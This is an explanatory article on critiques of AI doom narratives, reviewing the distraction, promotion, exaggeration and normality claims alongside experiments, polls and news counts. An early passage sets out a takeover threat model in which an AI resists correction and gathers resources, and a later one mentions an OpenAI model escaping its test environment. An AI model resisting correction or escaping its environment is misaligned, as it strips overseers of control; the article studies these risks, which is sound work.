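# Critiques of AI doom narratives and the case for treating AI as a normal product

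## What the critics of doom talk say

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, agreeing that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies, which build some of the world's most capable AI, have continued to develop and sell it. Scholars, journalists, engineers and officials have criticised this kind of warning ever since. They argue that it distracts from what AI products do to people now, that it helps the companies, that the best-known stories about AI doom are misleading, and that society should treat AI much as it treats other products.

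An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that people on both sides of the debate use the term interchangeably with "catastrophic" and "extreme" risk, and that most of them mean extinction. Critics use "doom narrative" for public talk that presents AI as a likely cause of extinction or social collapse. A large language model is a program trained on text to predict and produce language; today's chatbots run on such models. An agent is a program that repeatedly asks a language model what to do next and carries out the answer with software tools, for instance by running code or sending email. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task.

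Swoboda and colleagues describe two ways AI could kill everyone. In the first, a small group of people does the killing, with a pathogen or chemical weapon that AI helped them design and make. The second gets more attention, and it starts with the difficulty of stating exactly what we want, as King Midas learned when his food turned to gold. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources, so a system with a badly stated goal would have a reason to resist correction. If AI can also design better AI, which then does the same (recursive self-improvement), the system that resists may be a superintelligence, and people would probably lose to it.

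### From a conference joke to an editorial in *Nature*

In 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator, told a conference that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and that there would be great companies in the meantime. He co-founded OpenAI later that year. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, took the remark as at least partly a joke. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, reported that in the same interview Altman said he would commit perhaps $100 billion to AI safety research if he were President Obama, and that he had recently invested in a company working on it. Quoting the remark alone, as proof of cynicism or dread, leaves out his support for safety work.

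In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype". *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji and colleagues, 2022) explains it as criticism that depends on hype. The critic accepts the maker's inflated account of a product but calls the result bad. *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (Scherer) describes an episode that fits the term. Senator Bernie Sanders, a critic of the technology industry, released a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. For that number, his staff relied mainly on ChatGPT, which they had asked to judge the occupations.

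Some critics of present harms also assume that AI products work. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, studies software that is said to do something no software can do, such as detecting criminality in a face. A regulator who asks only whether such a product treats all groups fairly has accepted that it works. Sharma wants campaigners to ask first whether it can work at all.

The quarrel became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter had more than 27,000 signatures by early May. Its notes cite the 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", which describes the dangers of large language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) responded with *Statement from the listed authors of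 Stochastic Parrots*, which criticized the letter for "fearmongering and AI hype". They wrote that it addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power.

"None" was too strong, because the letter asks whether machines should flood our information channels with propaganda and calls for liability for the harm that AI causes. The objection to its emphasis is stronger, since it warns about "nonhuman minds" that might replace us but doesn't mention the workers who filter disturbing model outputs or the artists whose work the companies took.

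Two months later the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced the one-sentence warning. The organisation's stated purpose was to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks. The next day Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, asked the industry signers to take themselves literally. If they believed that existing systems or the immediate successors might wipe us out, they should shut their data centres and hand everything over to governments. (A signer could answer that the danger lies further off, or that rivals would simply carry on.)

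In June the journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price, who signed the pause letter, quotes it at length in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) to attack it. According to Price, the editors called the fearful narratives unconstructive and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. They also wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine benefits technology firms, because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them.

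### Four claims that need different evidence

That editorial made several claims at once, as most critics do. Separating them matters because a finding that refutes one may not affect the others.

According to the crowding-out claim, which some researchers call the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk takes attention, and with it money and legislation, away from present harms and product failures. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the version common in the press. Existential talk supposedly raises hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they plead for self-regulation, allows companies to steer discussion toward the future, and turns legislators' attention to systems that do not yet exist. They examined whether each effect occurred, whether doom talk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. Funding for generative AI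 did rise almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the claim were true.

The paper finds the claim that doom talk distracts from present harms largely unsupported, though it grants that some distraction is possible. One of its authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Much of its evidence shows only that interest in present harms held steady or grew while doom talk spread, and interest might have grown faster without the doom talk. A better test would show extinction headlines to some readers and not to others, then measure how much each group worries about bias or fraud. Counts of articles, bills and grants over several years can add to that evidence, particularly around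 events such as the May 2023 statement. A drop in concern about present harms after exposure would support the claim, while steady or rising concern would weaken it.

"Doomsaying is great marketing," the law professor Ryan Calo wrote in Undark in 2023. This promotion claim holds that companies' warnings work as marketing, whether or not anyone intends them to. Calo knew many of the people who had signed such warnings and thought most of them sincere. He argued that a technology that could end the world must be powerful, so businesses fear being left behind without it and governments fear losing to China.

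Evidence that the warnings won over customers or investors would support the promotion claim, as would internal documents that plan the warnings as publicity. Evidence that a company's own warning lost it customers or led to costly rules would count against the claim. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes three possible motives for the warnings: hyping the product, distracting the public from nearer harms, and seeking regulatory capture (rules shaped to suit the firms they govern, often by burdening smaller rivals). He rejects all three, partly because the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere, but it does little against Calo's version of the claim, because a sincere warning can also sell a product.

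Critics who say the danger is exaggerated argue that frightening stories about AI are misleading. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) traces one such story, told by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, about something GPT-4 supposedly did. His version nearly matches the one in OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures. The card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. Judging such a story requires the complete record, including every human instruction, and ideally a repeat of the test. The same applies to the alarm around particular releases, from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026.

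Other frightening stories are forecasts, and correcting an anecdote does not settle them. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the central forecast outright, writing that nobody knows how to build superintelligence and that enlarging language models will not be nearly enough. Measurements of what new models can do, and of how far AI speeds up AI research, are direct evidence on his claim. Such assessments date quickly. Calo was discussing the models of 2023 when he remarked that there was no obvious path from programs that predict the next word to an AI that evades every effort to contain it.

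Another argument for calling the forecasts exaggerated applies even if AI becomes superintelligent. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues observe that AI depends on people for its power stations, chips, mines and shipping. Before it could do without us, someone would have to automate the whole chain, and people could intervene at each major step. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would by definition be better than us at planning and persuasion, so it could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into supplying what it lacked. This is a fair reply to anyone who counts on being able to switch such a system off, but it assumes the system already has those powers. People can still intervene before then, and the pause letter was an attempt to do so.

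The normality claim is that society should describe, test and regulate AI as a normal product, sold with stated uses, costs and tested limits by a maker who answers for the harm it does. Its legal core, as Gebru and colleagues write, is that accountability lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have since developed the fullest theory of AI as a normal technology. The claim is partly a recommendation, which no measurement can prove, but it rests on facts that people can check. Slow adoption would support it, as would failures that resemble familiar defects and courts that manage to assign blame under existing law. Harms that spread too fast for a recall would count against it, as would systems that behave well in tests and badly in use. Swoboda and colleagues raise a further concern, which no record of past products can remove, that humanity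 may get only one chance to respond correctly to a superintelligence.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If headlines about extinction also make readers more worried about biased software, the crowding-out claim is false, but the headlines may still sell subscriptions. A warning can be good publicity and also correct. OpenAI's account of a test may leave out human help, and the capability may still arrive two years later. An official who fears extinction can also want chatbot makers to pay for the harm their products do this year.

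### Who the critics are, and what they want

Ethics scholars were the first to organise a reply to the pause letter. They mostly argue that doom talk crowds out attention to present harms and promotes AI companies. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of the four who answered the letter, still held this position in May 2026. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that the companies' warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts from environmental damage and the exploitation of labour. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* presents a similar argument from academic ethicists, who fault both the technology leaders who make such predictions and the reporters who invite them. Gebru and colleagues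 ask for rules that make companies disclose their training data and model designs, label synthetic media, and answer for their products' output. They also want a say for the people whom AI systems affect most, such as migrants, gig workers and artists.

Journalists have made the same two claims to a wider public. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages readers to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives grow very rich.

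The claim that AI's dangers are exaggerated is more prominent among engineers and computer scientists. Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), thinks the real risks lie elsewhere. Newport calls the companies' habit of warning about their own products "doom trolling", but in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs* (Newport, 2026) he argues for more outside scrutiny of them. He also holds that a reckless pursuit of superintelligence can do damage even if the goal is out of reach.

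Political economists see the danger as financial. Scherer, of the Open Markets Institute, argues that the threat to American jobs comes from a stock-market bubble that hype has inflated. Large technology companies are expected to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, and much of that money is borrowed. He wants policymakers to reject claims of imminent transformation, whether presented as a promise or a threat. The crash he forecasts could happen even if AI is useful, because borrowers could default on loans due within a few years if AI transforms the economy more slowly than investors expect.

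Investors and officials use some of the same language for other purposes. The venture capitalist Vijay Pande (2023), in *A.I. fear-mongering won't make the world a better place*, objected that fear would leave the world less hopeful. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on AI, said in September 2026 that the alarm was "becoming a panic" and that safety was up to the developers. An Anthropic engineer had resigned that month with a public warning, and *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that Sacks suggested someone had "orchestrated" the resignation.

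Bender and Sacks both say that fear of AI serves the largest companies, but they would write very different laws. The critics also disagree about how the fear serves these companies. *Nature*'s editors and Calo think doom talk helps companies avoid expensive obligations, since a promise to study extinction costs far less than repairing biased systems or paying displaced workers. Calo notes that Altman, one of the statement's signers, also warned the European Union that OpenAI would leave if its rules became too burdensome. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* suggests instead that an established company has something to gain from frightening people into regulation, because competitors can copy what OpenAI built. Doom talk should lead to weak rules for everyone on the first account, and to strict rules that small firms cannot afford to follow on the second. Both could happen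 in different places, but a single new law cannot be evidence for both.

The industry is also divided, and some senior people at the largest AI companies have argued against focusing on extinction, which complicates the claim that warning of doom is a sales technique. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote the essay against making extinction a global priority, while Google's AI chief signed the statement calling for it to be one. Swoboda and colleagues recount that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also told the public to concentrate on current problems.

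### Present harms or future risks

In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) call it a caricature to frame this dispute, as is often done, as a choice between two camps, one worried about bias, surveillance and labour, the other about extinction. Even the labels are misleading, because "short-term" harms such as discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and some "long-term" problems of control could do serious damage within a decade. People in both supposed camps doubt AI companies' sense of responsibility, blame competitive pressure and want stronger regulation. They also fear that design mistakes made now will be hard to reverse.

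The pause letter and the reply from Gebru and colleagues, both from March 2023, support this. Both call for ways to mark synthetic media and hold developers accountable for harm, and both object to leaving the decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that work on present harms can also reduce the risk of extinction.

Bristow and colleagues trace one source of the disagreement between the two sides to the probability each assigns to an AI nobody can control. Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He estimates that commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and offers that rate as a crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone. Richards and colleagues compare this sort of reasoning to Pascal's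 wager, in which an infinite loss, however improbable, outweighs every other consideration.

Extinction would kill eight billion people, a finite number, so the expected toll depends on the probability. If the chance is one in ten million, it is 800 deaths, and a sensible government might well put other dangers first. If the chance is one in ten, it is 800 million. In a 2024 survey cited by Alexander, more than half of 1,580 AI researchers put the risk of extinction, or of a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, at one in ten or higher. These estimates are judgments that can't be checked against past extinctions. Still, someone who wants to set the risk aside has to argue that they are too high by a very large factor, not just that present harms are real.

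Calo writes that society can in theory attend to both, but that money and attention are finite, and the May 2023 statement itself asked for a "priority". The two concerns do partly conflict over some policies. Richards and colleagues give the example of limits on the open release of AI models. Such limits make sense to someone who fears a system that escapes human control, but they can obstruct a regulator who wants outsiders to inspect the models or small firms to compete with large ones. Swoboda and colleagues mention a smaller case, removing bias from training data, which may do nothing about extinction. Audits and liability rules raise no such conflict.

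## Experiments on whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that extinction headlines reduce concern about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants and reported the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Alarming headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible, but there was no consistent drop in concern about bias, misinformation or job losses. This is the most direct test so far, though it covers only one version of the claim.

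### What participants read and how they answered

Hoes and Gilardi recruited adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender. Study 1, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. Study 2, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Study 3, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. Nobody could take part twice.

Each study had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines with short opening texts on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, the harm it does now, or its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

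Participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem, which the researchers call capability. The researchers later realised that this question may mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within the next ten years and how significant its impact would be if it occurred. Study 3 used all three ratings.

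Crowding-out would appear in these data as a negative number, meaning that readers of the extinction headlines rated immediate risks lower than the control group did. Hoes and Gilardi registered this prediction before each study, among 69 hypotheses in all. With so many tests a few will look significant by luck, so they also adjusted their P values upward. (A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.)

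The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on a five-point scale. A rise of 0.31 on a ten-point scale was not significant after adjustment. Without some effect of this kind, a finding that concern about present harms did not change would mean little, because participants might have ignored the headlines.

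The table gives the reported effects of the same headlines on ratings of immediate risks. The approximate intervals are calculated from the published effects and P values. Where a P value rounds to 0.00, the interval is the widest one consistent with that rounding.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Effect | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | 0.00 |
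| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven effects are increases, although only the one from Study 1 is significant after adjustment. The only decrease is in Study 2, where readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower than the control group did. Study 3 is a better reason to discount this decrease than its adjusted P value of 0.051, which is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. More people answered the same question in Study 3, and the effect was an increase of 0.11.

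That rise is compatible with no effect. With an unadjusted P value of 0.45, an effect of 0.11 is about 0.76 standard errors from zero, so one standard error is about 0.15. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from −0.18 to 0.40. If the control group had averaged 7 out of 10, the readers of extinction headlines would have averaged about 7.1, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 6.8 to 7.4. A drop the size of Study 2's would put the average at about 6.6, which is outside that range.

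Still, the gap between the two studies is bigger than chance would usually produce. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, while Study 3 had none. Study 2 also gave each person one randomly chosen statement for each type of risk, while people in Study 3 rated every statement. Either difference might explain the gap, or the drop might be a chance result among dozens of tests. Repeating the experiment with British readers would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication of any of the three studies.

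In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is strange if existential harm means the end of humanity, and it suggests that participants did not take the impact question to be about how many people would suffer.

### The version of the claim that survives

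These results count heavily against the idea that people can worry only a fixed amount, so that a story about extinction leaves them less concerned about other dangers. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes cautiously that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary by a writer who takes extinction seriously, goes further and cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

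The experiments don't rule out a small drop in concern about present harms, partly because participants saw only five headlines. The headlines moved beliefs about catastrophe by only a quarter of a point out of five, so any effect on other concerns would probably have been smaller still. On the ten-point capability scale in Study 3, belief in existential harm rose by 0.31, while the interval for present harms reaches down to −0.11, so a drop about a third as large as the rise would fit the data. Five headlines also can't reproduce years of exposure, which might wear down interest in present harms or make people warier of AI in general.

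Another difficulty is that everyone who takes the questionnaire is asked about present harms. A person asked about biased software may say that it matters a great deal even if she hasn't thought about it for months, and the critics are concerned with that lack of attention. The published test measured people's judgments of what AI can do, how probable it is and how much it would matter. It did not measure what they choose to read about or what they want a government to deal with first.

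A newspaper story about extinction may also displace another story. The control group in Zurich read nothing, so comparing it with the extinction group shows the effect of adding extinction headlines. It doesn't show what readers would have learned from an investigation that an editor rejected, or a reporter never proposed, because the paper wanted a story on superintelligence. Comparing the extinction group with the group that read about present harms would come closer, but would still leave out the editor's decision.

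Many critics were concerned with decision-makers rather than ordinary readers. In Scientific American in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote that research reports from corporate AI laboratories "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". The routes to distraction that Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed from the press involve investors, executives and legislators, so headline experiments on the public cannot test them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to language models, accepts the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Those effects could differ because a survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly, while an official with time for only one hearing has to choose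 between them.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at a public book event at Harvard. He talked for about 13 minutes, then discussed the argument and objections to it for about 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, before taking questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's views before and after the event.

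Of roughly 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from about 50% to about 70%, which overstates the change because people chose from seven broad bands and the median happened to cross from one to the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Fifty-four people gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

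The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised them and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them, though in such a small group this may be due to chance.

The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with that title, and was already far more worried than most. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers nearly the same question in 2023, without the condition about unimpeded companies, the median answer was 5%. People who attend such an event may also be unusually ready to accept its argument, so the size of the change is weak evidence of how anyone else would respond.

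A control group would have had to come from the same audience, perhaps by randomly assigning half of the people who signed up to a talk on another subject. Without one, it is hard to tell how much the argument itself changed people's answers. Some people may have wanted to agree with the speaker, and others may have thought harder about a question the second time they saw it. The comparison also leaves out about half of the people in the room, who may have reacted differently. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two people who analysed the results.

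This survey did not test whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms, because it contained no question about present harms. Agreement that the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, but respondents did not have to say what should receive less attention.

Arguments about extinction don't always raise people's estimates of the risk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 people in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read one of eleven texts, including a control, and then estimated it again. In the first poll, more people lowered their estimates than raised them. Readers may be reminded of an argument's weak points, or find it less frightening than what they had imagined.

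### Risk messages and support for regulation

The important question for public policy is whether frightening people about the future makes them more or less willing to regulate AI now. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI governance in Study 2, but in the article they test for distraction using only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact. Research from 2025 and 2026 addresses the question in other ways.

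Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI in an October 2025 survey of 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of fifteen rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

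The researchers take extinction seriously and want a public movement for regulation, so they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead. Their result suggests that campaigns about extinction may be using money that would be better spent on messages people find more compelling. It also makes it harder to believe that extinction has captured the public's attention. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the pause letter and the 2023 statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, after reports of suicides linked to chatbots. But the survey only ranked the messages against each other, and did not measure whether reading any of them changed a person's support for a law.

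Some campaigners combine present harms and future catastrophe in one message. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), from the consultancy Engagious, covers focus groups held in July and August 2026 in which participants registered their reactions as they listened. The account that worked with both conservative and liberal men and women began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Focus groups are too small to give reliable percentages, but present and future harms evidently can support each other in a single message.

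A much larger study measured which kinds of regulation people prefer. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for governing AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, about four times the gap for either of the other choices.

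Respondents who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. If warnings of extinction make AI seem riskier overall, as Study 1 in Zurich weakly suggests, they might also raise support for rules on surveillance and dismissals. However, Lundgren and Tallberg randomised the proposals, not the respondents' fears, so this finding is a correlation. People who already wanted strict rules may be more likely to call AI risky. An experiment that assigned people to read about extinction and then asked them to divide a fixed budget between present and future risks would answer the question more directly.

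### Which AI risks worry people most

When pollsters list possible effects of AI, Americans are most pessimistic about the familiar ones. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 adults in June and July what type of impact AI would have on various areas over the next 10 years. A negative impact on personal privacy and data security was expected by 69%, compared with 61% for children's safety online, 58% for jobs and 51% for the accuracy of online news. The list did not include extinction, so the poll can't show where it would have ranked.

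YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, from March 2026, reports that 84% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about technology's effects on misinformation and 83% about its effects on privacy, while 41% were concerned that a technology would cause the end of the human race. The questions were about technology in general, but the ordering matches the one in Zurich.

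Estimates of how many people fear extinction by AI depend heavily on the question. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September after a run of warnings about rogue AI agents, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from May and June in which 27% called extinction from AI likely. Both can be accurate, since someone who puts the chance at one in twenty may be very concerned without thinking it likely.

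Only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and still left AI out of their top two. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is too absorbed by extinction to notice anything else. It also shows why ratings of seriousness are a poor guide to political priorities.

The Quinnipiac University Poll also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52%, and AI agents for 33%. The question doesn't separate present harms from future ones, because a person could use AI to commit fraud today or cause a pandemic later. In the same poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported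 in the same month that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Over time, fear of extinction and concern about nearer harms have risen together. The Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked about 300 Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next 100 years. The share who mentioned AI without prompting rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 34% in August 2026. The organisation calls the method rough and puts little weight on the exact figure. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that the share of adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026.

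Opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area, an even more local worry, grew faster. It rose from 49% to 61% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys of February to March and June to July 2026. Most of the same people answered both times, so a change in the sample doesn't explain the rise. If worry about extinction simply crowded out worry about present harms, we would expect the opposite pattern. But these trends are weaker evidence than an experiment, because better AI and more news about it could raise every kind of concern at once.

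Trends in fear of extinction also differ by politics. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Both groups presumably heard many of the same warnings. Claims about how doom talk affects "the public" may therefore miss large differences in who takes it seriously.

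### Whether the warnings harm mental health

Newport also complains that doom trolling damages public mental health. That claim could be true even if extinction headlines don't reduce concern about present harms, since a person may worry about both extinction and her job and sleep badly as a result.

Surveys have found that many people fear AI. In King's College London's *AI and the future of work*, a survey of 2,000 people in the United Kingdom in April 2026, 41% agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) covers a Chapman University survey in which Americans were more afraid of what AI might do to politics or the economy than of climate change or of not having enough money for the future. Neither result measures mental illness or even distress in daily life, since someone can agree that AI frightens them but rarely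 think about it.

Such figures also don't show the cause. The fears in the Chapman survey concern politics and the economy, and a worker who expects to lose her job to AI has reason to be anxious whether or not any executive predicts extinction. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 48% of Americans expected AI to have a negative impact on mental health and well-being, but the question was about the effects of AI itself, which would include dependence on chatbots, rather than the effects of warnings about it.

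Trippenbach and colleagues argue that most of the public will dismiss talk of extinction, which is a reason to doubt that the warnings cause widespread distress. They cite research in which people reminded of death defend themselves by minimising or rejecting the message. The quarter of voters who expect extinction but rank other issues higher may be doing something similar. But the same research starts from the finding that awareness of death causes intense anxiety, and people who can't push the thought away could suffer a good deal, even if they are few.

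To test Newport's claim, researchers would need to assign some people to read the warnings and others to read something equally gloomy about another subject, then follow both groups for weeks with a standard measure of anxiety. Hoes and Gilardi recorded feelings toward AI in Study 2, but those don't measure symptoms. Until someone runs such a study, the case for harm to mental health rests on anecdote. Individual accounts of despair can show that some people suffer, but not how many, or whether those people would have been anxious about something else. Good evidence of harm would be a reason to give warnings more carefully, but would have no bearing on whether they are correct.

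## Counts of news coverage, legislation and funding

Experiments on readers test responses to headlines that an editor has already chosen. Talk of extinction could also crowd out present harms earlier, in newsrooms, legislatures and foundations. If so, stories about bias and fraud should become scarcer, bills on these problems should stall, and the people who work on them should lose funding. Researchers have counted news stories in some detail, but the evidence on laws and grants is patchier. The American midterm elections of November 2026 give a rough idea of which AI issues reached voters.

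### How much AI news is about extinction

In the broadest count so far, extinction makes up a small part of the news about AI's harms. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related terms. They kept only national outlets and retrieved the text of 42,853 articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o then listed every negative impact reported in each article and sorted the impacts into categories. It found at least one impact in 16,312 articles.

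The table gives the six categories that GPT-4o identified well enough to use. The last two columns are calculated from the published shares. An article can count in several rows.

| Category | Examples | Share of articles on harms | Approximate number | Share of all AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% | 8,250 | 19.3% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% | 5,370 | 12.5% |
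| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to self-worth | 14.2% | 2,320 | 5.4% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment | 8.3% | 1,350 | 3.2% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% | 1,180 | 2.8% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% | 300 | 0.7% |

"Societal" leads "existential" partly because the researchers defined it very broadly. But narrower topics also appear more often than existential risk, with economic risks in 25.3% of the articles on harms, privacy in 13.6% and discrimination in 13.0%. The existential category is itself broad, since it includes AI that slips out of control and causes a war.

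The last row gives the critics more support. Existential stories outnumbered environmental ones by almost four to one, which fits Lennard's complaint about data centres. The count shows that reporters gave very little space to AI's use of energy and water, but it can't show that one kind of story displaced the other.

When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 impacts, GPT-4o scored 0.60 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and it put 14.6% of the impacts in a plainly irrelevant category. These errors make 7.2% a rough figure, although they would have to be far larger for extinction to match job losses. A bigger problem is that the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, because of paywalls and dead links, and the newspapers that officials and investors read are often behind paywalls.

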